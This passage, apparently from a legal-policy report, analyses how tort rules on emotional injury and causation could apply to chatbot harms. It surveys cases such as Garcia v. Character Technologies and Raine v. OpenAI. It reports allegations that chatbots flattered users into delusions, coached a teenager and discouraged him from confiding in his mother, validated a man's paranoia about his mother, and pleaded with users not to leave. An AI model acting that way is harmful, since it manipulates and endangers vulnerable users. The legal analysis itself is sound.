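Some people are distressed by carelessness towards them rather than by seeing someone else hurt. According to Stephen Molien's complaint, a Kaiser hospital doctor misdiagnosed his wife with syphilis and told her that her husband should be tested. She suspected him of an affair, and the marriage broke up. In *Molien v. Kaiser Foundation Hospitals* (1980), a majority of the Supreme Court of California called him a "direct victim" and allowed him to sue, although he had no physical injury.

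The majority in Molien's case gave two reasons for abandoning the physical injury requirement. The requirement let in weak claims that involved a trivial bruise while excluding claims for real mental illness without physical injury. It also encouraged people to exaggerate headaches and nausea in order to qualify. The majority preferred to let the jury decide from the evidence whether the distress was genuine. The circumstances supported Molien's claim, since almost anyone would expect a false diagnosis of syphilis to upset a marriage.

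But the decision didn't explain who counts as a direct victim. If the term covered anyone whose distress a careless person could foresee, the decision had removed the limits on how many people could sue. The Supreme Court of California narrowed the term twelve years later, in *Burgess v. Superior Court (Gupta)* (1992). Julia Burgess had sued her obstetrician over a delivery in which her son lost oxygen and suffered permanent brain damage. She was under general anaesthetic for part of it and could not have met the bystander requirements. The court held that she didn't need to, because her doctor already owed her a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable care towards her. A "direct victim" is now someone to whom the defendant owed such a duty, whether the defendant assumed it, the law imposed it, or it arose from their relationship, and not just anyone whose distress was foreseeable.

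The court also argued that if only mothers who were awake could sue, obstetricians would have a reason to sedate them. A legal threshold for chatbots might likewise change how developers behave. A developer that became liable only when it knew a user was ill might decide not to look for signs of illness.

*Burgess* also bears on relational harm, because the mother could claim for her fright, grief and shock, but not for the loss of her son's affection and companionship. California lets a husband or wife claim for the loss of a spouse's companionship, including when the spouse's injury is mental, as the court held in *Molien*, but it refuses parents and children the same claim. The estranged sister in the physics case would therefore have no such claim, although she may have lost as much as some spouses do.

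### Ordinary people and vulnerable ones

In *Molien* the court borrowed its test of seriousness from a 1970 Hawaii case, *Rodrigues v. State*. Under that test, distress is serious if a reasonable, "normally constituted" person would be unable to cope adequately with the stress of the situation. In a 1943 case that the California court quotes in *Dillon*, English judges similarly said that a driver may assume that people in the street have enough fortitude to bear the sight of an accident.

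This appears to conflict with another old rule, that defendants must take their victims as they find them. If a careless driver knocks down a man with an unusually thin skull, the driver must pay for the whole injury, even though most people would have had only a bump. The Third Restatement applies the same principle to people with existing mental conditions.

Courts usually decide in two steps. They first ask whether the carelessness would have seriously injured an ordinary person's mind. If so, the defendant pays for everything the claimant suffered, even if a fragile claimant suffered more than an ordinary person would have. If not, a fragile claimant gets nothing. In *Mustapha v. Culligan* (2008), a Canadian man developed a major depressive disorder after he saw a dead fly in an unopened bottle of drinking water. The court accepted that he was ill, but he lost because a person of ordinary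 fortitude would not foreseeably have become ill.

The woman in the physics case had already had one depressive episode. If ten weeks of nightly flattery and lost sleep could have made a robust person seriously ill, she could recover damages for her whole illness. If they would have made ill only someone with her history, she would probably lose, unless the developer knew about that history. She may well have told the chatbot about it. Courts would then have to decide whether the developer counts as knowing what is in a transcript that no employee has read.

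The ordinary-person test is also less persuasive for a company with hundreds of millions of users than for a driver. A driver can't know who will be on the pavement, but the company can be certain that many of its users have had depression or psychosis, even if it doesn't know which ones. It would be odd to let it design only for robust users. O'Brien similarly argues that a standard of ordinary sensitivity is a poor measure of highly sensitive people's distress. But the opposite rule would make a company liable whenever any reply, however sensible, upset a fragile user. As a reasonable compromise, courts could require care towards common and predictable vulnerabilities while keeping the ordinary-person test for rare ones.

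The fly made Mustapha ill, so a count of injuries would include his illness. The test is for deciding what a defendant can fairly be held liable for, and a count of harms that used it would leave out the people most likely to be hurt.

### Deliberate and reckless infliction

American courts are more generous when the defendant meant to cause distress or recklessly disregarded the risk. Washington's highest court, in *Kloepfel v. Bokor* (2003), lists three elements of this tort, which it calls outrage:

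1. extreme and outrageous conduct;
2. intentional or reckless infliction of emotional distress;
3. severe emotional distress as a result.

A claimant doesn't need a physical injury to be compensated for emotional distress. In a 1952 case about rubbish collectors who had threatened a competitor, the Supreme Court of California reasoned that bad enough behaviour is better evidence of real distress than a physical symptom would be. Moral blame matters as well. The Wisconsin Supreme Court said in *Alsteen v. Gehl* (1963) that a person who treats another as an object to manipulate, humiliate and scorn should pay for any "disabling emotional response".

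The judges' reference to manipulation described deliberate mistreatment of a particular person, which does not readily cover companion apps that plead with users not to leave. The law does not recognise a chatbot as having intentions, so a claimant would have to show what people at the company intended or knew. Ordinary sycophancy would rarely qualify, because a developer that trained a model on users' approval may only have wanted to satisfy them. A developer that learned that a feature was feeding users' delusions, and kept it because those users stayed online longer, would be much closer to recklessness. The Second Restatement's commentary adds that conduct may become outrageous because the defendant knows that the other person is unusually susceptible. A history of depression can therefore strengthen a claim for recklessness, even though it weakens a claim for carelessness.

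### Relationships where serious harm is likely

The Third Restatement, which the American Law Institute published in 2012, brings these lines of cases together in four sections. Section 45 defines emotional harm as impairment of, or injury to, a person's emotional tranquillity. The later sections narrow this very broad definition. Section 46 restates the tort of intentional or reckless infliction of emotional harm. Section 48 covers bystanders, who must be close family members and perceive the event as it happens.

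Section 47 applies to carelessness that directly causes the claimant serious emotional harm in either of two situations. The carelessness may have put the claimant in immediate danger of bodily harm, which is the zone of danger test without the need for physical symptoms. Or it may have occurred in one of certain "categories of activities, undertakings, or relationships" where carelessness is especially likely to cause such harm.

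In *Hedgepeth*, the District of Columbia Court of Appeals adopted a version of the second route from a draft. A clinic had wrongly told Terry Hedgepeth that he had HIV. He presented evidence of severe depression and damage to his work and personal life over the five years before another clinic corrected the mistake. He would have lost under the older rule because the false diagnosis put him in no physical danger, but the court allowed his claim to proceed. It held that a defendant must take care to avoid causing serious distress if it has an obligation to look after the claimant's emotional well-being, or if its relationship with the claimant necessarily involves that well-being. In either case, the duty applies only if carelessness is especially likely to cause serious distress. Other courts have applied similar rules to therapists, funeral homes, and telegraph companies that mishandled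 news of a death.

As far as emotional well-being is concerned, there is a good case for adding companion apps to this list, because a developer that markets a friend or romantic partner is selling emotional support and inviting users to rely on it. An app that presents itself as a therapist resembles the existing categories even more closely.

The likelihood of serious harm is a bigger obstacle. A false diagnosis of HIV would devastate almost anyone, whereas flattery may leave many users unharmed. Whether serious harm is likely enough among heavy users depends on how often they become seriously ill. An abrupt change to the product may be the kind of carelessness that fits section 47 best. If a company deletes or rewrites a companion that people have loved for two years, it can expect many of them to grieve, much as a funeral home can expect a family to suffer if it loses a body. Even then,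 only users who suffered serious harm could claim compensation.

General assistants fit less well. In *Hedgepeth* the court repeated the principle that the scope of a defendant's undertaking determines the scope of its duty, and a company that offers help with recipes and spreadsheets hasn't obviously undertaken to protect users' emotional well-being. But a rule limited to companion apps would probably miss most of the people at risk, because few people who turn to AI for emotional support use those apps. Courts could find that a developer has undertaken more when it advertises a general assistant for emotional support, or when the assistant keeps up an intimate role for months.

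The judges in *Hedgepeth* accepted this exception partly because a relationship limits liability to identifiable people whom the defendant has agreed to serve. An obstetrician takes on one mother at a time, but a chatbot company takes on millions of users, and one careless update can reach all of them in a day. This is close to the situation the floodgates argument describes. However, the company's revenue grows with its users, and it can test an update on a few thousand people before releasing it to everyone. Neither is true of the driver who looks away for a second, so large numbers seem a weaker argument for protecting a chatbot company than for protecting the driver.

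Terms of service might also limit a claim. Courts in the District of Columbia generally enforce agreements not to sue over ordinary carelessness, but not over gross negligence or fraud. They may also refuse to enforce an agreement not to sue if the transaction affects the public interest.

### England and Canada

In English courts, anyone who sues over a careless act that caused only mental injury must prove a recognised psychiatric illness. Grief, fear and humiliation do not qualify unless they develop into a diagnosable illness. The Supreme Court of Canada rejected this requirement in *Saadati v. Moorhead* in June 2017. According to York University's *SCC Makes Promising Move Towards Destigmatizing Mental Harm* (2017), the decision departed from the approach in the United Kingdom, New Zealand and Australia.

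Mohsen Saadati was in a truck when another vehicle hit it. Friends and family testified that he had changed from a charming, funny man into a sullen one with sudden mood swings. The trial judge did not accept any expert diagnosis but still awarded him 100,000 Canadian dollars for mental injury. An appeal court overturned the award because he had not proved a recognised illness, and the Supreme Court of Canada restored it.

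Equal treatment was central to the court's reasons. A person with an injured back doesn't have to prove that the condition has an official name. BLG (2017), a Canadian law firm, quotes the court's conclusion that requiring a diagnosis for mental injuries would give their victims less protection "for no principled reason". The court also saw no necessary connection between a diagnosis and the injury that a careless person ought to foresee (Law Times, *No necessary relationship between reasonably foreseeable mental injury and diagnostic classification*). A driver can foresee that a crash may damage somebody's mind without knowing what a psychiatrist would call the result. The law firm Wagners quotes a passage in which the judges attributed the English approach partly to "dubious perceptions of psychiatry".

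The court also answered the floodgates argument. A claimant must still prove the usual elements of negligence, which Hawes (2017), in *Mental Injury and Negligence Law*, lists as a duty of care, a breach of it, damage, and a factual and legal connection between the breach and the damage. The injury must also be "serious and prolonged" and go beyond the ordinary annoyances, anxieties and fears of life in society. Mondaq's *Physical and mental injury equal under the law* reports that the court kept the ordinary-fortitude test and said that nobody has a legal right to happiness. An expert's opinion can still help a claimant. York University nevertheless raises the concern that without a diagnosis requirement, nobody can predict how far liability will extend.

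The two approaches correspond to tests of severity from the previous section. English courts rely on diagnosis, while Canadian courts look at how the person's life has been affected and for how long. In the variant of the physics case where the woman never saw a doctor, an English court would need a psychiatrist to conclude afterwards that she had been ill, and the transcripts would help. A Canadian court could rely on her sister and colleagues, as the trial judge relied on Saadati's family, although a lawyer might dispute whether ten weeks is prolonged. Canada's approach is better suited to chatbot injuries, because psychiatrists have not settled how to classify them and many of the people affected avoid doctors. But it depends on witnesses who knew the person well, and someone who has withdrawn into conversations with a chatbot may have few.

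### The physics case under each rule

The table assumes that the woman can prove that the developer was careless and that the chatbot caused her illness. Both would be hard to prove.

| Rule | Would her claim pass? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Physical impact | No | Nothing touched her. |
| Physical symptoms | Probably | She lost sleep for ten weeks and then needed hospital care. |
| Zone of danger | No | The conversations put her in no immediate bodily danger. |
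| Bystander rules (*Dillon*, *Thing*) | Not relevant to her; her sister would fail | The sister saw no injury take place. |
| Direct victim (*Burgess*) | Unclear | The developer may not have owed her a duty to protect her mental health. |
| Normally constituted person | Unclear | Her earlier depression may have made her unusually vulnerable. |
| Intentional or reckless infliction | Probably not | She would need evidence that the developer knew of the danger and ignored it. |
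| Restatement (Third), section 47 | Unclear | A court would have to recognise her use of the chatbot as a special relationship. |
| England: recognised illness | Yes | Psychiatrists recognise delusional illness. She would still need to prove a duty of care. |
| Canada: serious and prolonged injury | Probably | Her illness was grave, though fairly short. She would still have to pass the ordinary-fortitude test. |

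### Honest claims and limited numbers

Several of these filters provide some evidence that a claim is true. Outrageous behaviour or an event like a false HIV diagnosis makes severe distress believable. A psychiatrist's diagnosis also helps, although it depends heavily on what the patient says. Physical symptoms are weaker evidence, since people can exaggerate a headache as easily as fear, and physical impact is almost no evidence.

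The requirements that a plaintiff be at the scene and be a close relative mainly limit the number of claims. A mother who finds her son in the road a minute after a car hits him may suffer just as much as one who saw it happen. *Rethinking Intentional Infliction of Emotional Distress* points out that California refuses claims by unmarried partners, while Wisconsin allowed one by a mother who had not seen the accident. Counting successful lawsuits to measure emotional injury would therefore also capture these differences between states. The zone-of-danger rule helps a little both to limit claims and to identify genuine ones, since people in physical danger usually are frightened, but it excludes many others who are telling the truth.

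Some evidence supports strict filters. In *Molien*, Justice Clark's dissent cites a 1944 study by a Dr. Smith of 301 cases in which people claimed injury from a mental shock. Smith thought the evidence properly established causation in only 55 of them, or 18%, and concluded that courts would have done more justice overall by refusing every claim based on mental shock alone. The figure suggests that people readily accept causal explanations without enough proof. It doesn't show that the other 246 claims were false, because a shock may have caused an injury even if the evidence didn't prove it, and the cases dated from 1850 to 1944, when doctors knew much less about mental illness. Smith also found that most of the claimants had unusually low resistance to mental shocks, which is a reason to expect injuries among vulnerable people rather than to doubt that they happened.

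The better defence of the rules that limit the number of claims, given in *Thing*, is that courts need predictable boundaries because somebody has to pay damages. This defence doesn't apply to a hospital or a researcher who records chatbot injuries, since they award no damages. They have no reason to exclude the sister for not being in the room, or the woman for having been depressed before. They do have reason to require, as courts do, serious injury and evidence beyond the person's own account.

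Anyone setting a threshold for chatbot harms should also expect the complaint in *Molien* about exaggerated headaches to apply. If a register of chatbot injuries accepted only people who had been in hospital, families and lawyers would learn to emphasise hospital visits, and the register would gradually fill with cases presented to fit that rule. Recording sleep, work, relationships and diagnosis separately would reduce that pressure, since no single item would decide whether a case was accepted.

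## What have courts decided so far about chatbots and mental injury?

As of 25 October 2026, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury, according to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a review of federal dockets and the websites of state attorneys general. Judges have mostly ruled on whether lawsuits may continue and which court should hear them. Those rulings show which legal arguments might succeed, but they are poor evidence on whether chatbots injure anyone.

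### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell, died by suicide in February 2024. That October she sued Character Technologies, which makes the companion app Character.AI, along with its two founders and Google, which had supplied the company with computing services and later rehired the founders. By her account, Sewell spent months talking to characters from *Game of Thrones* and came to feel he was in love with one of them. He became withdrawn, left the school basketball team and did worse in class. A therapist, who did not know about the app, diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and blamed social media.

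In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the case proceed after the defendants asked her to dismiss it. Their broadest argument was that the First Amendment's protection of speech barred every claim. Conway agreed that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, much as a beer seller had relied on her customers' rights in an earlier case. But she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The defendants had compared it to video games and social media, which the First Amendment protects, without explaining why words strung together by a language model should be protected too.

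The defendants also argued that the app was a service, so the law on defective products did not apply. Courts generally refuse to treat ideas and words as products. Conway cited a mother who lost her case after claiming that a video game had inspired a player to stab her son. But a Florida court had treated the Lyft app as a product when someone hit by a Lyft driver claimed that the app's design had distracted the driver. Conway likewise treated the app in Garcia's case as a product where her claims concerned its design, but not where they concerned the ideas expressed in the conversations. The design claims covered features such as the lack of age checks and reporting tools and the programming of characters to imitate human mannerisms.

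Sycophancy could fall on either side of that line. The woman in the physics case could argue that training the model to agree with people made it defective. The developer could answer that her complaint was about what the model told her.

The defendants argued that the negligence claim failed because they had no duty to protect Sewell from himself. Florida law normally imposes such a duty only on someone with custody or control of the person, such as a hospital, and Garcia conceded that they had neither. Conway still found a duty, because Florida also requires care from anyone who creates a foreseeable risk to others and can control it, and Garcia had alleged that the defendants knew the app was risky. If other courts adopt this reasoning, the developer of a general assistant could owe its users a duty even if it never undertook to look after their feelings.

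Conway permanently dismissed one claim, intentional infliction of emotional distress. Florida courts typically require offensive physical contact before they find conduct outrageous, and all the conduct in this case happened on a screen. A court that applied this requirement strictly would reject almost any such claim against a chatbot company. Conway added that the conduct was directed at Sewell and that his mother was not present for it.

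### What the ruling left undecided

On a motion to dismiss, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they support a plausible legal claim. No witness has testified and no expert has examined the records. Because the judge isn't weighing evidence, "plausible" doesn't mean "probable", and the standard doesn't belong on the scale that runs from reasonable suspicion to clear and convincing evidence. When Conway wrote that Garcia had adequately alleged that the app caused her son's death, she was assessing the complaint and made no finding about whether the app caused it.

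At trial, Garcia would have had to prove her claims, and the defence would probably have asked about the diagnosis, the therapist's opinion about social media, and whatever else was happening in Sewell's life. The ruling is also a single trial court's reading of Florida law, so judges elsewhere can disagree with it. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman warns that early wins like this one may give plaintiffs false hope about how such cases will end, although he also thinks plaintiffs' lawyers may overwhelm the AI industry.

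The case never went to trial. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported that in January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed to settle, and the judge closed the case, giving them 90 days to finish the agreement or ask to reopen it. According to KEYT, the defendants had also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. Moen found on the docket that Garcia dropped her case permanently on 15 October 2026, after the courts gave the required approvals. Three other families' cases against the company ended the same way that month. The terms are not on the docket.

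A settlement is weak evidence about whether a chatbot caused the harm. A company may pay because it expects to lose, or because a trial would be expensive and would put a bereaved mother in front of a jury. The family may accept because it might get nothing at trial. The settlements are also hard to count. The New York plaintiff described hers as part of a "global settlement" with "numerous claimants", some of whom may never have filed a lawsuit.

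Lawsuits against Character Technologies are unlikely to answer these questions. The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, and in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) it told users that it would wind the platform down if it found no suitable buyer. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) quotes the company's chief executive blaming legal, regulatory and operational troubles.

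### *Raine v. OpenAI*

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI over his death by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT coached him, became his closest confidant over several months, and discouraged him from telling his mother how he felt. They also allege that the conversations continued even though OpenAI's systems had flagged hundreds of his messages.

In its answer to the lawsuit, OpenAI called Adam's death a tragedy but cited the same chat history in denying that ChatGPT had caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also said he had told the chatbot that he had had serious risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he first used it.

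Both of OpenAI's points are relevant, but neither settles the matter. The hundred referrals show that the chatbot did not simply ignore the danger, but also that signs of danger came up about a hundred times and the conversations went on. A jury would need to know what the chatbot wrote between referrals. The earlier risk factors make it more likely that Adam would have died even without ChatGPT. But he had lived with suicidal thoughts for years, so they don't by themselves explain why he died when he did. Something may have changed in his last months, and the chatbot is one of several possible causes.

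### Substantial factors

Under California's standard jury instructions, a defendant's conduct counts as a cause of harm if it was a "substantial factor", meaning one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than a remote or trivial factor, but it need not be the only cause. Adam's parents could therefore win even if the jury thought his earlier illness had contributed more than ChatGPT did.

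The substantial-factor test is less generous to plaintiffs than it sounds. In most cases the instructions add the but-for test, under which conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it. The main exception is for separate causes that would each have been enough alone, like two fires that burn down one house. Without the exception, whoever started either fire could escape liability because the other would have destroyed the house anyway.

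Causation also depends on the company's wrongful conduct, not the mere existence of its product. If a jury found that OpenAI's only fault was letting very long conversations continue, it would have to decide whether Adam would have lived if ChatGPT had ended them. That is harder to answer than whether he would have lived without ChatGPT.

### When suicide breaks the chain

Courts traditionally treated suicide as the person's own deliberate act, which broke the legal connection between a defendant's carelessness and the death, even if the carelessness had contributed to it. Lawyers call such an act a superseding cause.

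California recognised exceptions in *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), in which a widow accused several people of threatening and humiliating her husband before he took his own life. The appeal court held that a careless person can be liable if the carelessness caused a mental illness that produced an uncontrollable impulse to suicide, but not if the person who died understood the act and could have resisted. Someone who meant to cause serious distress can be liable in both situations, provided the distress was a substantial factor in the death.

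Long transcripts could hurt a family's case under the first exception. A company could point to weeks of lucid conversation as evidence that the person understood and controlled what he was doing. The family could answer that an illness can take away someone's control without making him incoherent.

Courts also make an exception for defendants whose job includes preventing suicide. A psychiatric hospital can't excuse its failure to watch a suicidal patient by pointing out that the patient died by suicide, since it was supposed to prevent that. But in *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the Supreme Court of California refused to extend this duty to pastors who had counselled a young man before his suicide. His parents argued that the pastors should have sent him to a professional.

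*Nally* seems different enough from the Raines' case that it should not decide it, although a chatbot company would want the same treatment as the pastors. The parents in *Nally* mainly complained of a failure to refer their son for help, whereas the Raines allege that ChatGPT made things worse while also making referrals. The company also designs, tests and sells the system that talks to users. Conway's ruling doesn't resolve the issue either, because she found a duty of care under Florida law but did not analyse whether the suicide was a superseding cause.

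Like the ordinary-person test, the rule on superseding causes decides who has to pay, so anyone counting harms should leave it out.

### Harm to people who never used the chatbot

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. His estate is suing OpenAI in federal court, alleging that ChatGPT validated his belief that his mother was spying on him. A bank acting for Adams's estate had already sued in a California state court (The Answer San Diego, *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*).

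OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause the federal case because of the one in state court. He refused in April 2026 because the two cases did not overlap enough. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that he pointed to differences in the alleged harms, including claims about violence to a third party and about suicide. The ruling lets both cases proceed at the same time but does not address whether ChatGPT contributed to either death.

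Adams's estate has to connect a chatbot to a killing that someone else carried out. OpenAI faced a similar claim in a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, where it argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A count that included only injured users would also leave out Adams.

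Courts can act more quickly when somebody may still be in danger. In April 2026 a woman told a San Francisco court that her ex-boyfriend, recently released from a mental health facility, would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI had suspended his account the day before she sued. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that the judge ordered the account to stay blocked and her lawyers to receive his chat logs. A temporary block is a minor burden, so the judge did not first need to decide whether ChatGPT had caused any harm.

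### The coordinated cases in California

Most of the lawsuits against OpenAI are now before one San Francisco court. In February 2026 the court coordinated twelve of them as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and contributed to psychological decline. Tech Justice Law, which represents some of them, explains in its *Case Update* that the cases raise common questions of law and fact and that a single court will manage them before trial. Families won't have to argue the same points separately, but each will still have to prove what happened to its own relative.

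By December the group had grown to 33 cases before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*. The number of cases had nearly tripled in ten months, but that is a poor guide to how fast injuries are rising, because news coverage and a few law firms also bring in plaintiffs, and many of the events happened long before anyone sued.

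OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, so the stricter rules on defective products don't apply. The families answer that the company's choice to put emotional intimacy ahead of safety was a design defect. Schulman could adopt Conway's middle position in *Garcia*, but he doesn't have to. When KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* appeared on 1 December 2026, the families were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible.

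Some of the plaintiffs are suing over their own illnesses. Allan Brooks, whose case is listed in San Francisco County Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), alleges that ChatGPT convinced him he had made a mathematical breakthrough. His may be the closest of the lawsuits to the physics case. Paul Hebert, who founded a support organisation called the AI Recovery Collective, alleges months of psychological harm in 2025. Tech Observer reports that his claims include emotional distress and product liability, and that he accuses OpenAI of not responding to four notifications about suicide. A disabled man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking before he attempted suicide (Carroll, 2026, *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt*). Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits in October, one over the death of a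 15-year-old and the others over harm to users' mental health.

### Why deaths are easier to sue over

The limits on emotional distress claims mostly don't apply when somebody has died. Every American state has a wrongful death statute, which lets close relatives sue over the death itself, even if they didn't see it happen or develop symptoms of their own. In *Garcia*, the claim for deliberately inflicted distress failed partly because Garcia was not present, but her absence did not block her claim over Sewell's death.

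The damages relatives can recover also differ. California parents can claim for the lost companionship of a child who has died, but not of a child who survives with a severe mental illness.

Brooks and Hebert have no such statute to rely on. To prove negligence, they may have to show that OpenAI owed them a duty to protect their mental health. Product liability is also difficult because the Second Restatement's rule on defective products, which Florida has adopted, covers "physical harm" to the user or the user's property, and a delusion does not obviously qualify. The man with bipolar disorder also faces the ordinary-person test.

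Lawsuits are a skewed sample of chatbot injuries. Lawyers who are paid only if they win will prefer cases with a death, a young victim and a long transcript. Someone who lost three months to a delusion and then recovered has a claim that is harder to win and less to gain from suing, so even if such people greatly outnumbered those who died, the lawsuits might not reflect that.

### Suits by state attorneys general

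State governments can avoid some of these problems by suing over what a company told the public. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The October suits mainly allege that OpenAI claimed without basis, especially to parents, that its products were safe when they were harmful. The harms they allege include encouraging delusions, failing to discourage suicide, giving dangerous medical advice and damaging critical thinking. The states also cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was trying to build dependence.

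A private plaintiff would need to connect such claims to an injury. Conway noted that someone suing under Florida's consumer protection law must prove a deceptive or unfair act, causation and actual damages. Attorneys general usually don't have to prove causation or damages when they ask only for penalties or an order to stop, because the wrong is the misleading statement itself, whether or not it harmed anyone. The details vary by state, and a state seeking compensation for particular residents would have to show what they had lost.

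The approach has worked against a social media company. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law and set $375 million in civil penalties. The state was not suing over any one child's injury.

A win for the states would not prove that ChatGPT made people ill, since it might show only that OpenAI promised more safety than it could support. Bernard and Hendrix found large identical passages in the eight October suits, and the states share the same lawyers, so the suits are not eight independent assessments of the evidence.

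California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, accusing it of making deceptive safety claims and being a public nuisance (KSBY, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as health or safety. A nuisance claim doesn't require proof about any one person, but it requires a connection between the company's conduct and a problem in the population. General causation therefore matters more for this claim than for the claims about deception.

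### What happened with social media

Lawsuits over social media addiction are a few years ahead of those over chatbots. Crowell & Moring's *California Cases to Watch in 2026* describes the OpenAI suits as similar litigation that is just beginning. Families, school districts, states and Native American tribes have brought thousands of social media claims. Courts try a few "bellwether" cases first, because the results help both sides estimate what the rest are worth.

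In March 2026, the first Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent towards a young woman who had used their apps since childhood, and found that their negligence was a substantial factor in harming her. California's test did not require jurors to find that the apps were the only or main cause of her problems. The verdict shows that a jury can accept a link between a product's design and a slow decline in someone's mental health. But the case concerned one woman's history with social media, so it is not evidence that chatbots have the same effect.

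Lawyers disagree about how much one verdict should count for the next plaintiff. That summer a lawyer for the second and third plaintiffs asked the judge to try their cases together, and a lawyer for Meta objected that they were "fundamentally different", according to Law360's *Social Media Cos. Fight Bid To Merge 2 Bellwether Trials In LA*. Meta's objection has some merit, because two teenagers may use the same feature for the same number of hours and have very different families, schools and medical histories. Chatbot cases will differ even more, because no two users have the same conversation.

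The states' federal case against Meta also went further than *Garcia* did. The judge mostly refused both sides' requests for summary judgment, which would have decided the case without a trial, according to Law360's *Meta Social Media Addiction MDL Headed For August Trial*. At summary judgment, a judge looks at the evidence gathered and asks whether a reasonable jury could find for either side. This is a more demanding test than assuming that the complaint is true. State attorneys general then settled with Meta in August.

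Plaintiffs suing over chatbots have two advantages over those suing over social media. A federal law, Section 230, protects internet companies from most liability for what their users post, but this defence is harder to use for a chatbot's replies because they come from the company's own model. There is also usually a complete transcript, while few people could reconstruct everything they saw in years of scrolling. The transcript proves what the chatbot wrote, but plaintiffs still need other evidence to prove its effect on the reader.

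### Two proposals for changing the law

Some scholars think courts should adapt negligence law to AI rather than wait for new statutes. Ramakrishnan makes two proposals in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (*Yale Journal on Regulation*, 2026).

The first is a wider duty of care, under which courts would compensate people for emotional or economic injury when a model's behavior closely resembles serious human wrongdoing. Deliberately encouraging someone's suicide is a crime in California, so a chatbot that urged a user to die would be a clear example. A user who survived could then sue for mental injury without having to show a special relationship with the company.

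The second is a "behavioural malfunction" doctrine, adapted from product liability. If a new car's steering fails, the owner may be able to put the case to a jury without identifying the faulty part, because steering doesn't normally fail unless something is wrong with the car. Ramakrishnan would apply similar reasoning to a model that acts much as a criminal or deliberate wrongdoer would, or clearly violates legitimate expectations of safe performance. The plaintiff could reach a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. This would help people like Brooks, who can't see how a model was trained or tested.

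The wider duty would probably not cover ordinary sycophancy. A friend who tells a woman that her bad physics is brilliant commits no crime or tort. A user would have a better argument if a chatbot had invented evidence that her family was plotting against her. Even then, it would be hard to compare the chatbot's conduct with human wrongdoing, because many crimes and torts depend on what a person intended, and the same sentence may be cruel in one conversation and part of a story the user asked for in another.

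The malfunction doctrine is similarly hard to apply to chatbots. People broadly agree on what a car's steering should do, but not on what a chatbot should do when a lonely user wants to talk until four in the morning. If juries decided this case by case, developers might make their chatbots refuse to discuss sadness, which would hurt users who benefit from those conversations. Courts could reduce this risk by limiting the doctrine to behaviour that almost nobody would defend.

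Under both proposals, the plaintiff would still have to prove cause. A malfunction can take the place of evidence of carelessness, but the woman in the physics case would have to show that the malfunction, rather than her earlier illness or her lost sleep, put her in hospital.

Ramakrishnan also raises a problem with tort liability in general. A developer that investigates the dangers of its models and publishes the results may be giving evidence to the people who will sue it, so the threat of lawsuits can discourage research that everyone else depends on. He concludes that liability after the fact is not enough, and that government bodies or credible independent experts should have the power to check that developers are looking for these risks before anyone is hurt.

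## How can one tell whether a chatbot caused one person's injury?

At least three explanations other than the chatbot could account for the woman's illness in the physics case.

Her illness may have come first. People who are becoming manic often sleep little, talk a lot and feel that they are on the verge of something important, and a chatbot is available at three in the morning when friends are not. In that case, the long conversations would be a symptom. Or something else may have led to both the conversations and the illness. If she had lost her job that spring, she would have had empty evenings and worries that kept her awake, and lost sleep can itself contribute to psychosis.

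The chatbot may also have shaped what the woman believed without making her ill. Delusions have long drawn on the technology of their day. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* cites work from 1919 on a schizophrenic delusion about an "influencing machine", with parts such as invisible wires connected to the patient's bed. Nobody thinks the technology of 1919 caused schizophrenia. If the woman had fallen ill in 1990, she might have become just as sure of her discovery from reading a library book.

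Given this possibility, finding the chatbot's phrases in the woman's delusion would be misleading evidence that the chatbot caused it. Höfler (2005), in *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, points out that a single case usually offers no objective way to tell what caused an outcome. His exception is a case where investigators can match a bullet to a particular gun. Repeated phrases don't provide that kind of match, because they only show where she got the words.

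### Causing, triggering, worsening and failing to interrupt

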